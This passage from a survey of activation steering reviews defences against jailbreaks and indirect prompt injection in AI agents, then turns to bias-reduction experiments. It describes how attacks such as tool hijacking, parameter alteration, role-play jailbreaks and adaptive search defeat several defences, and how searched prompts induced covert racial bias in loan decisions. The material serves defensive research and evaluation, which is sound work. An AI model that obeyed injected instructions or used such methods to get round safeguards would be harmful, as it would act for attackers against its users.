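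*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated one of the circuit-breaker paper's hardest tests a month later. In this test, the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input, so the input doesn't have to consist of real words. The attack originally succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time against Mistral and 9.6 per cent against Llama-3. A better-designed version raised these rates to 57.2 and 51.7 per cent, and to 100 per cent when it also sampled several answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

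Schwinn and Geisler point out that three models without circuit breakers also failed every time, and that the attack is unrealistic against a company's closed model because outsiders can't edit its inputs in this way. Their result therefore matters mainly for models whose weights are public. The attack's 100 per cent success rate shows that the original figures depended on the weakness of the earlier attack as well as the strength of the defence, but not how much extra effort the defence required of the attacker.

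In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) later found larger losses of ability when they applied circuit breakers to three other models. The models stopped between 70 and 87 per cent of attacks across seven fixed kinds. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 81 to 48 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96 to 17 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 79 to 73 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. The original circuit breakers paper had reported losses of under 1 per cent on its general benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues used circuit breakers as a baseline for their own method, and less careful tuning may explain part of the difference.

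### Steering harmful inputs and sparing the rest

A vector strong enough to make a model refuse every jailbreak usually makes it refuse harmless requests too. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, adding a plain refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B raised the defence success rate, the share of attacks that fail, from 48 to 100 per cent. But the model then answered only 4 per cent of safe questions that sounded suspicious, down from 92 per cent.

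Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, adjust the push to each input using two readings. The first is along the rejection direction r, the average activation on harmful requests the model refused minus the average on those it answered. The second is along g, the average on harmless requests it answered minus the average on harmful ones it answered. The edit is

h′ = h + λ₁r + λ₂u, where u = (r·g)r

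The coefficient λ₁ depends on the reading along r and grows as the activation gets further from refusal, while λ₂ depends on the reading along g and grows as the request looks more harmless. Since u is a multiple of r, both pushes act along the same line, and the second cancels the first on harmless requests.

The second reading is necessary because harmless requests can also be far from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests on three test sets averaged between −41 and −51 along r, within the range of −26 to −75 for the jailbreaks. Along g, harmless requests averaged between 6 and 18, and jailbreaks between −13 and −26. Without the second push, the model still stopped 92 per cent of attacks but answered only 74 per cent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98 per cent.

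Applying both pushes raised the defence success rate over seven kinds of attack from 41 to 92 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30 to 86 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. General answer quality hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues call the defence adaptive because its coefficients change with the input, but they tested it only against fixed attacks.

AlphaSteer tries to guarantee that harmless requests receive almost no push. It replaces the constant vector with a matrix D, so the edit depends on the activation:

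h′ = h + λDh

Sheng and colleagues collect activations on many harmless requests and find the directions along which these activations are close to zero. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. They set D = MP and choose M so that Dh is close to the refusal vector r when h is the activation for a known harmful request. They fit M by ordinary regression with a penalty on large entries.

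Suppose harmless activations always have a third coordinate of 0 and the harmful training examples have a third coordinate of 2. P keeps only the third coordinate, and M can turn a value of 2 into r. The harmless activation (3, 1, 0) then receives no push, and the harmful activation (3, 1, 2) receives all of r. A new jailbreak at (3, 1, 0.5) receives a quarter of r, which may not be enough. The guarantee therefore protects harmless requests that resemble the sample but doesn't ensure that every harmful request receives a push.

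Against the seven fixed attacks, AlphaSteer's defence success rate was 92 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 97 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 98 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. The average score on four tests of usefulness changed by less than two points in each model.

The results in the two papers are hard to compare, even though both papers used the same three models, six of the same seven kinds of attack and GPT-4o as the judge. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B resisted the same kind of role-playing attack 92 per cent of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test and 25 per cent of the time in Sheng and colleagues'. CAST, the conditional method mentioned earlier, stopped 34 per cent of attacks on Gemma-2-9B in the first paper and 73 per cent in the second. In the second paper, it also made all three models fail every mathematics problem, apparently because it mistook the problems for harmful requests. The choice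 of prompts and the way researchers set up a rival method can affect the results as much as the method itself.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared these defences without proposing one of their own. For each of four models, they chose 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful and 10 harmless variants of each request. Half of the harmless variants kept the structure of the original request, and half reused its alarming words in an innocent context. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless variants answered.

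| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Constant refusal vector | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

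AdaSteer and AlphaSteer were usually more selective than the constant vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, AlphaSteer left about a quarter of the harmless variants unanswered, and AdaSteer about a third. Most of AlphaSteer's extra refusals on this model were for requests with the same structure as the original, so it had partly learned to react to the form of the request.

General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless variants the model answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral and Gemma by about 10 points each, much more than its developers' own tests of usefulness would suggest. Canesse and colleagues note that these methods are sensitive to their settings. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that AlphaSteer did worse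 than its own method on three models, and the developer of CounterSteer, a rival defence described below, reports that AlphaSteer did worse than CounterSteer in a pilot.

### Capping activations along the Assistant axis

Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would comply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to keep the model in its usual role instead of detecting the harmful request. They had models answer questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant axis is the model's average activation in its usual role minus the average over the other roles.

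They then set a minimum for the activation's component along this axis. With v as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as the minimum, the rule is

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

If τ is 2, a component of 0.5 rises to 2 and a component of 3 stays at 3. This clamps only activations that have moved too far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues call it activation capping, although here the limit is a minimum. They set τ to the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. Capping helped only when they applied it at several neighbouring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

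The test used 1,100 prompts, each combining a character with a harmful question. Without capping, 65 to 89 per cent of these prompts produced harmful answers in the three models tested, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent and preserved performance on four benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, a 60 per cent cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks successful.

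Lu and colleagues selected the layers and the cap based on results from these same tests, so a new set of prompts might show a smaller benefit. The axis also measures distance from the Assistant, which is only loosely related to harm. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. An attack that doesn't change the model's role may not trigger the cap.

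### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

Agents are models that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. The instructions can look harmless, because the problem is that the agent obeys someone other than its user. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) distinguishes two ways the agent can fail. In tool hijacking, the agent takes an action the attacker chose, such as sending an email the user didn't ask for. When parameters are altered, the agent takes the right action but gets a detail wrong, such as paying a bill into the wrong account.

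CounterSteer's steering vector d is the difference in means between cases where a model followed an embedded instruction and cases where it didn't. The system subtracts it from the activation of every token that came from a tool, then restores the activation to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The direction d has length 1, σ is the usual spread of activations along d, and α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and ασ is 3, subtraction gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5). The system applies the edit to all tool content, suspicious or not, so an attacker has no detector to fool. It doesn't apply the edit to the user's instructions.

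Before using a direction, Russinovich checked that subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions and that adding it made the model follow more. This ruled out directions that only detected attacks. One such direction separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at 30 per cent. Four of the five models passed both parts of the check. The fifth already followed every injected instruction, so adding the direction couldn't raise its rate.

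On 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, CounterSteer reduced the attack success rate from 47.5 to 7.9 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9 to 7.2 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Both models kept about 94 per cent of their normal performance on tasks without an attack. In gpt-oss-20b, all the remaining successful attacks were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved text, which CounterSteer isn't meant to handle.

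Russinovich then assumed an attacker who knows the defence. In one test, an automated search tried 24 wordings of each attack against gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer running. It found a wording that hijacked tools in 3 of 18 cases and one that altered parameters in 13 of 18. Without CounterSteer, it found one that altered parameters in all 18. With so few cases, the true rate for tool hijacking could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 39 per cent.

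Another test used AutoDojo, a program that rewrites the injected text in response to what the defended agent does. After six rounds, it succeeded in 67 per cent of cases against gpt-oss-20b without a defence and 17.5 per cent with CounterSteer. The rates for Qwen3-30B were 73 and 19 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 38 to 31 per cent. Most of the successes against gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer came from the texts the program started with, and rewriting added only about 3 percentage points.

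In the test that gave the attacker the most information, an optimization program was given the exact steering vector and strength. The texts it produced compromised 2 of 52 cases with the defence and 22 of 52 without it. The program altered only the end of the injected text, so a broader search might compromise more cases.

The altered parameters are a more basic problem because the model seems to select them too late for CounterSteer's edit to affect them. Linear classifiers could barely predict from activations on the injected text whether the attack would succeed, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. At the point where the model wrote the altered value, the classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.90. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning before adopting the value.

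Russinovich therefore also tried steering while the model was writing. In 65 cases, 4 attacks succeeded with this addition and 5 without it. The search for wordings still worked in 11 of 18 cases. Against SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, the same search worked in 1 of 18, although SecAlign's training had included similar wordings. CounterSteer can also reduce performance when the model must reason about the retrieved text itself. When Russinovich put test questions inside tool results, gpt-oss-20b's mathematics score didn't change, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 11 points and its score for following detailed instructions fell by 15.

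### What fixed and adaptive tests can show

A fixed test uses the same prompts against every defence, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing methods. It measures protection against people who reuse known jailbreaks, probably a large share of real attackers. A defence that fails the test certainly has a weakness, but one that passes has only been shown to resist attacks like those in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes the common practice of testing defences on old collections of jailbreaks, many of which worked mainly on earlier models. In the paper's own tests, automated searches and human attackers broke 12 well-known defences, either completely or to a large extent.

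The two kinds of test gave very different results for CounterSteer on the same model. Russinovich replayed 2,018 texts that had succeeded in a public hacking contest, in 2,052 episodes. They worked 128 times on gpt-oss-20b without a defence and never with CounterSteer. A search of 24 wordings with CounterSteer active then altered the parameters in 13 of 18 cases. This weakness couldn't show up in the replay because most of the contest texts that worked without the defence relied on imitating the format of a user's message, which is close to what the steering vector suppresses.

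Adaptive tests also show that an attacker who keeps trying can have a good chance of success even when few attempts succeed. Against CounterSteer, only 3 of 432 attempts at tool hijacking succeeded (under 1 per cent), but each success was in a different case, so the attacker succeeded in one case out of six.

Even an adaptive test can't show that a defence has no weaknesses. A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the search was poor, as the retest of circuit breakers showed. The result is therefore a minimum for what attackers can achieve, and it applies to the budget and methods used. Russinovich gives this caveat about his own attempts to alter parameters by optimization, which did no better than ordinary injected text.

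Defences that look similar on fixed attacks can differ under adaptive ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested two ways of training a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain one. Activation consistency training stopped nearly all fixed and adaptive attacks on most of the five models. BCT used the same training pairs but did much worse when the attacks were adaptive.

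## Experiments on social bias

Zou and colleagues (2023) tested steering on social bias with StereoSet, a dataset that pairs stereotyped sentences with anti-stereotyped ones, such as "It's so cold there" and "They have so many beaches" after "My friend is from Norway". They derived a direction from the items about race and subtracted it from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's activations while the model wrote case descriptions of invented patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Steering reduced the share of women among the patients from 97 to 55 per cent and the share of Black women from 60 to 13 per cent.

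The direction came from racial items but also changed the balance of men and women. Zou and colleagues took this as evidence that the model represents different kinds of bias along one shared direction. The number of women didn't fall just because there were fewer Black women. The share of women also fell among the other patients. Out of every 100 patients, this group included 37 women among 40 patients before steering and 42 women among 87 patients afterwards.

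Still, these figures cover one illness, one model and one direction. A vector that made the model's descriptions more varied would give the same result, and so would one that made the model mention women less often. Testing an illness for which the model mostly invents male patients would help separate these explanations, because removing a bias should produce more women there. The right shares are also unclear. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, so having fewer Black patients doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more accurate.

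*Investigating Bias Representations in LLMs via Activation* also used StereoSet and plotted activations for gender, race and religion. The stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples separated fairly well, especially for gender and race. This suggests the model distinguishes them, but not that the three kinds of bias share a direction.

### BBQ and eight steering vectors

Most later experiments use BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), which has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. In one, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old have a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. The possible answers are the older person, the younger person and "Cannot be determined". Half of the questions have an ambiguous context, so the right answer is that the person can't be determined. The rest are disambiguated, meaning that the context reveals who it was. The right answer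 to a disambiguated question fits the stereotype in some cases and contradicts it in others.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight steering vectors for Mistral 7B Instruct, one each for age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each vector was the first principal component of the activation differences across 300 contrastive pairs. The two inputs in a pair had the same BBQ question and differed only in the answer letter, with the less stereotyped answer in the positive input. Starting each prompt with an instruction to consider the relevant kind of bias improved results for six of the eight vectors.

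A simple classifier could separate the two sides well starting at about layer 13, and steering at that layer also raised accuracy noticeably. The researchers therefore steered layers 13 and 14. On a question about which of two men was driving a speeding car, the text didn't say who was driving, but the unsteered model chose David Li over Timothy Schneider, while the steered model chose "Can't answer".

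Siddique and colleagues compared the vectors with three other methods: instructing the model to be fair and avoid stereotypes, having it write several answers and check each for bias (Self-Debias), and fine-tuning it on the same BBQ data. The table gives the average change from the unmodified model, in percentage points for BBQ, CLEAR-Bias and MMLU and in points on a 100-point scale for StereoSet. CLEAR-Bias tests whether jailbreaks bring out stereotypes, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

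| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +8.9 | +5.2 | −3.2 | −16.3 |
| Self-Debias | +3.3 | +1.6 | not applicable | −9.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.2 | +2.2 | +8.8 | −23.4 |
| Steering | +12.8 | +8.3 | +1.1 | −3.9 |

Steering did best on seven of the eight kinds of bias in BBQ. The exception was religion, where it scored 58.0 per cent, compared with 65.7 for the instruction and 67.3 for fine-tuning. The religion vector also lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline in this experiment because it left the model with 27.3 per cent on MMLU, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so the training had damaged the model badly.

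Siddique and colleagues tried steering coefficients between −2 and 2 on separate validation questions. Averaged over the eight vectors, the best was 1.6, which raised BBQ accuracy by 13.6 points but lowered MMLU by 3.8. Larger coefficients lowered BBQ accuracy as well, presumably because they had begun to damage the model's general ability to answer questions.

### How a lower answer rate lowers the bias score

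BBQ accuracy counts right answers. Its designers also defined two bias scores, which measure how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. Let p be the share of the model's substantive answers that fit the stereotype, leaving out "unknown". The score for disambiguated questions is

disambiguated score = 2p − 1

This is 1 if every substantive answer fits the stereotype, −1 if none does and 0 if they balance. The score for ambiguous questions multiplies the same quantity by the model's error rate. Since "unknown" is always right there, any substantive answer is an error, and the error rate is the same as the answer rate:

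ambiguous score = answer rate × (2p − 1)

If a model answers 90 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 70 per cent of its answers fit the stereotype, its bias score is 0.9 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.36. Steering that halves the answer rate to 45 per cent also halves the score, to 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, even if 70 per cent of the answers still fit the stereotype. A model that never answers scores 0, the same as a model whose answers show no bias.

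Answering fewer ambiguous questions is an improvement, because the model shouldn't guess who forgot the meeting when the text doesn't say. It becomes a problem if the model also stops answering questions whose answers are in the text, or if researchers report the lower score as a change in the model's preferences.

Steering vectors may be especially likely to have this effect. In an ambiguous question, the biased answer names a person and the right answer is "unknown", so a difference in means between the two captures whether the model commits to an answer as well as the stereotype. Buttigieg, Madigan and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument in *Latent Space Bias Directions in LLMs Capture Confidence, Not Fairness*. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Buttigieg and colleagues found that contrastive directions can encode confidence and that steering with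 them can make a model decline to answer.

Li and colleagues tested how this affects BBQ scores, using five models and up to 28,824 questions. Their direction was the average activation on stereotyped answers minus the average on non-stereotyped ones. They left "unknown" answers out of the calculation, so any effect on the answer rate couldn't come from having those answers in the pairs. They applied projection removal with a factor of 8, a drastic edit that multiplies the activation's component along the direction by −7.

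The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories for Qwen2.5-7B, by an average of 0.143. The disambiguated score fell in only 8 of the 11, by an average of 0.020. The table shows five categories before and after steering. Its answer rates are for ambiguous questions.

| Category | Ambiguous score | Answer rate | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.915 → 0.815 | 0.066 → −0.005 |
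| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.076 → 0.017 | 0.907 → 0.900 | −0.023 → −0.051 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

The problem is clearest for religion, where the ambiguous score fell slightly because the model answered far fewer questions. Among the questions it did answer, the net preference for stereotyped answers (the ambiguous score divided by the answer rate) rose from 0.09 to 0.15.

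A lower score can also mean more bias. For race and ethnicity, the disambiguated score fell from −0.023 to −0.051, so the model moved further from balance in the anti-stereotyped direction. Measured by distance from zero, bias on disambiguated questions shrank in 4 of the 11 categories, grew in 6 and stayed the same in 1.

To check whether the model abstained on the right questions, Li and colleagues looked at 1,500 ambiguous and 1,500 disambiguated questions from six categories. Steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 20.8 per cent of the disambiguated ones. The direction therefore hardly distinguished questions the model should leave open from those it should answer. Two thirds of the mistaken changes were in religion, where the steered model answered only 8 per cent of the disambiguated questions correctly. In the nationality, age and disability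 categories, steering changed fewer than 3 per cent of disambiguated answers to "unknown".

### How far the criticism reaches

The change in answer rates explains only part of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B. If only the answer rates had changed, and not the preferences, the average ambiguous score would have fallen by about 0.04, less than a third of the actual fall. For socioeconomic status, the net preference among the questions the model answered dropped from 0.42 to 0.04. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, since the model answered a different set of questions after steering.

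The conclusion also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues report that, under the same kind of edit, the raw share of stereotyped answers for age fell from 50.9 to 43.0 per cent of all questions, but only because the model answered fewer of them. Among the questions it did answer, the share rose from 51.5 to 55.2 per cent.

They then tried many combinations of layer, strength and category. Across 99 settings, the answer rate accounted for a median of 4 per cent of the change in stereotyped answers. It accounted for more than half of the change in 17 per cent of the settings and for more than all of it in 11 per cent. They describe the Qwen2.5-7B setting as a stress test rather than a typical case. Researchers can't tell in advance whether the answer rate will account for much of the change, so they need to report the answer rate each time.

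In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering didn't change the ambiguous score in any of the six categories tested, and it changed the answer rate little in five of them. The disambiguated score fell in all six, so the vector did change which people the model chose. A model that always followed the text would score about 0, because BBQ balances stereotyped and anti-stereotyped right answers. Steering often overcorrected, leaving the score further from 0 than the unsteered model's in five of the six categories. In one category the score went from 0.083 to −0.381. At that score, only 31 per cent of the substantive answers fit the stereotype when about half should, so many of them must contradict the text.

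StereoSet is a useful comparison because its third option is an unrelated sentence instead of an "unknown" answer. Across four models, steering hardly changed how often the model preferred a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one. The preference for stereotyped sentences rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most 0.03.

The criticism applies less directly to Siddique and colleagues' results, because they report accuracy instead of the ambiguous score. They don't give the answer rate or separate ambiguous questions from the others. If half of their test questions were ambiguous, as in BBQ as a whole, a model that always chose "unknown" would get 50 per cent. The steered model averaged 65 per cent, so it can't have chosen "unknown" every time. But the gain of 12.8 points could have come entirely from choosing "unknown" more often on ambiguous questions, if accuracy rose by about 26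 points on those questions and didn't change on the others. That would be a useful improvement, but it wouldn't show that the model's preferences had changed.

Some other evidence counts against this explanation. Steering raised scores on CLEAR-Bias by 8.3 points, and the sample question from that benchmark offers only two groups to choose from. Refusals could still have contributed to the gain if the scoring counted them as non-stereotyped. Siddique and colleagues also added their vectors instead of removing a component. When Li and colleagues added their direction to Qwen2.5-7B, the share of stereotyped answers about age fell by 2.6 points, and almost none of this drop came from the answer rate. However, steering raised scores least on StereoSet, the only one of the three bias benchmarks whose scoring does not allow for abstaining.

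An ordinary prompt can also reduce stereotyped answers by making a model abstain more often. Li and colleagues told an unsteered, later version of Mistral-7B to abstain. The share of "unknown" answers on ambiguous questions about age rose from 0.4 to 25.1 per cent, and stereotyped answers fell from 49.1 to 34.2 per cent. About four fifths of that fall occurred because the model answered less often. Abstention also complicates comparisons between unsteered models. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) reports that some models become less fair when they must choose an answer, and that heavy abstention makes Gemini less useful.

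Li and colleagues also found that, in one test, the religion vector did no better than random directions of the same length. They note that without this control, they would have reported an effect that wasn't there. Together with the weak religion results on Mistral 7B, this suggests a method that works for one kind of bias can fail for another.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on a kind of decision that companies now delegate to them. They gave the models real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They showed each résumé several times, changing the name and pronouns to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with identical résumés.

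Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt described the task simply, the differences were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The differences rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 points to 11. The bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and it persisted when the researchers deleted all phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

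Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and allowed only a yes or no answer. Having models explain their reasoning first removed the difference, but adding the instruction to be selective brought it back. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

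To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial examples to calculate a race direction and a gender direction at every layer. They then clamped each activation's component along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If activations for Black candidates averaged 1 along the race direction and those for white candidates averaged 3, the component would be set to 2 for every candidate. Clamping suits this purpose better than adding a fixed vector, which would leave the gap between the groups in place.

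The edit reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in all the open models and settings tested, and usually to less than 1 point. It also worked when the résumé contained no name and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Colleges can signal things besides race, but a direction found from names and explicit mentions of race reduced the difference, which suggests that race accounted for part of it. The researchers could test the edit only on the open models, not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

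MMLU scores, which measure general ability, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

Another side effect was a change in how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple setting, acceptance rates moved by less than 2 points. In a realistic one, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent, and Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9. The correction of bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main cause of these changes, can't fully explain the Gemma result. With a gap of 12 points and an average of 53.5 per cent, the two groups would have rates of 47.5 and 59.5. Accepting everyone at the favoured group's rate would therefore raise the average only to 59.5. The edit made Gemma more lenient as well as less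 biased, which would matter to an employer with a limited number of interviews.

In work published in 2025, other researchers reduced implicit bias by adding race-related activations to models instead of neutralizing race. They argue that safety training can stop a model from representing race in an ambiguous prompt, and that the model then doesn't apply its safeguards against racial bias. Which edit helps may therefore depend on where in the model's processing the bias arises.

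### Mortgage decisions and hidden bias

A model can treat two groups equally and still represent them differently. In a Bank of England study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma-3-12B approve or deny artificial mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with the same income, credit score, loan and location, but with one name typical of white Americans and the other typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

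They then subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names at each layer. The length of this difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at the two layers where they compared them.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations. For 32 approved applications with white names, adding it at layers 18 to 24 changed almost all the approvals to denials at the highest strength. Subtracting it for denied applications with Black names changed far fewer denials to approvals. They call this an asymmetric latent bias.

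The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering had the most effect on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably change decisions but made the model incoherent, and the two permitted answers together had less than half of the probability. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model, so auditing one model reveals little about another.

The asymmetry may not be about race. If steering in one direction lowers the chance of approval, steering in the opposite direction should raise it, but the number of changed decisions also depends on how close the applications were to the approval threshold. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of the applications, including many with very low credit scores. If denied applications were further from the threshold on average, the same amount of steering would reverse fewer denials than approvals, regardless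 of the applicants' names.

The size of the added vector is another concern. A coefficient of 1 would reproduce the average difference between the two sets of names, and Gemma approves both sets at nearly equal rates, so a difference of this size has almost no net effect. At a coefficient of 40, the added vector is about 40 per cent as large as the activation. Tripathy and Buckmann ran a control with differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, and the researchers used the same coefficients, so their length may explain part of the contrast. Random vectors of the same length as the between-race vectors would be a better control.

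The same problem affects their comparison between layers. When they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, a coefficient of only 10 changed every approval, and they conclude that the late signal is relevant to decisions. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer than layer 24's own, so a lower coefficient doesn't mean a weaker intervention.

Their experiments with prompts are closer to what could happen in practice. They had another language model search for instructions that would make Gemma deny more applicants with Black names without telling it to discriminate by race. On new applications, the most effective prompt produced approval rates of 37.6 per cent for white names and 10.0 per cent for Black names. It told Gemma to consider each applicant's "social credibility", including name and regional markers. The most effective prompts from three other searches produced gaps of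 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. Gemma refused a direct instruction to deny Black applicants, so testing it only with openly racist prompts would have missed this bias.

Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters on 500 training pairs was also enough to make it deny applicants with Black names. This shows that the bias is easy to add. It is weaker evidence that the model was already biased, because the training directly rewarded discrimination and needed only some difference between the names that the model could use.

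### Steering as a bias audit

Tripathy and Buckmann propose adding steering to the tests that regulators use. A company might have to show that adding the vector for race, gender or age at the layers that matter most doesn't systematically change its model's decisions. They cite earlier work in which researchers bypassed a model's refusals and found biased preferences that the refusals had concealed.

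*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) argues for a similar audit, in which an auditor with access to the model's internals changes the activations and observes how sensitive the output is. Auditors usually test for bias by changing the text, such as the name on an application, but abstract concepts like race and gender are hard to isolate or change precisely in words.

Auditing a model with steering vectors can find weaknesses that a test of ordinary outputs would miss, and may reveal information that other tools don't. Tripathy and Buckmann's steering vector changed Gemma's decisions, even though their search of its activations with sparse autoencoders found no features that clearly represented race. But a model that is sensitive to steering doesn't necessarily treat people unfairly. An audit also needs random vectors for comparison and steering strengths close to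 the differences that occur naturally. Otherwise a model could fail because the auditor had pushed its activations far outside their usual range.

### Choosing or training vectors for fairness

Researchers can also use measured unfairness to choose the edit. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses it to choose only the strength of the steering vector. The vector is the difference between the model's activations on an input and on a copy with the sensitive attribute changed. The method tries a range of strengths and, at each one, measures the attribute's remaining effect on the prediction and the model's accuracy. It repeats these measurements on 1,000 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty of each point on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

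Li and colleagues chose the direction itself by its effect on the answers. For each BBQ question, they calculated how small changes to the activation would affect the model's scores for the anti-stereotyped, stereotyped and "unknown" answers. Averaging these over the questions gives three gradients, g_A, g_S and g_U. Moving along g_A − g_S raises the anti-stereotyped answer relative to the stereotyped one as fast as possible. They then removed the part of this direction that lies along g_U:

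w = (g_A − g_S) − [(g_A − g_S)·g_U / ‖g_U‖²] g_U

For example, if g_A − g_S is (2, 1) and g_U is (0, 1), then w is (2, 0). A small step along w changes the balance between the two people without changing the score for "unknown". Larger steps can still change that score because the model's response is not linear.

This direction was almost at right angles to the usual contrastive one, with an average cosine of −0.016. The contrastive direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of "unknown" answers to new questions by 7.1 percentage points, while the new direction lowered it by 0.5. Accuracy on disambiguated questions fell from 48.3 to 45.8 per cent with the contrastive direction and rose to 49.3 with the new one. The new direction changed preferences four times as much as the contrastive one, but only by 1.6 percentage points. It also damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text much less, raising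 perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.6 to 12.8, compared with 101.3 for the contrastive direction.

In a test on questions about age, directions computed without removing g_U did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from using gradients of the answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, where the contrastive direction barely affected the answer rate, the new direction made preferences slightly worse.

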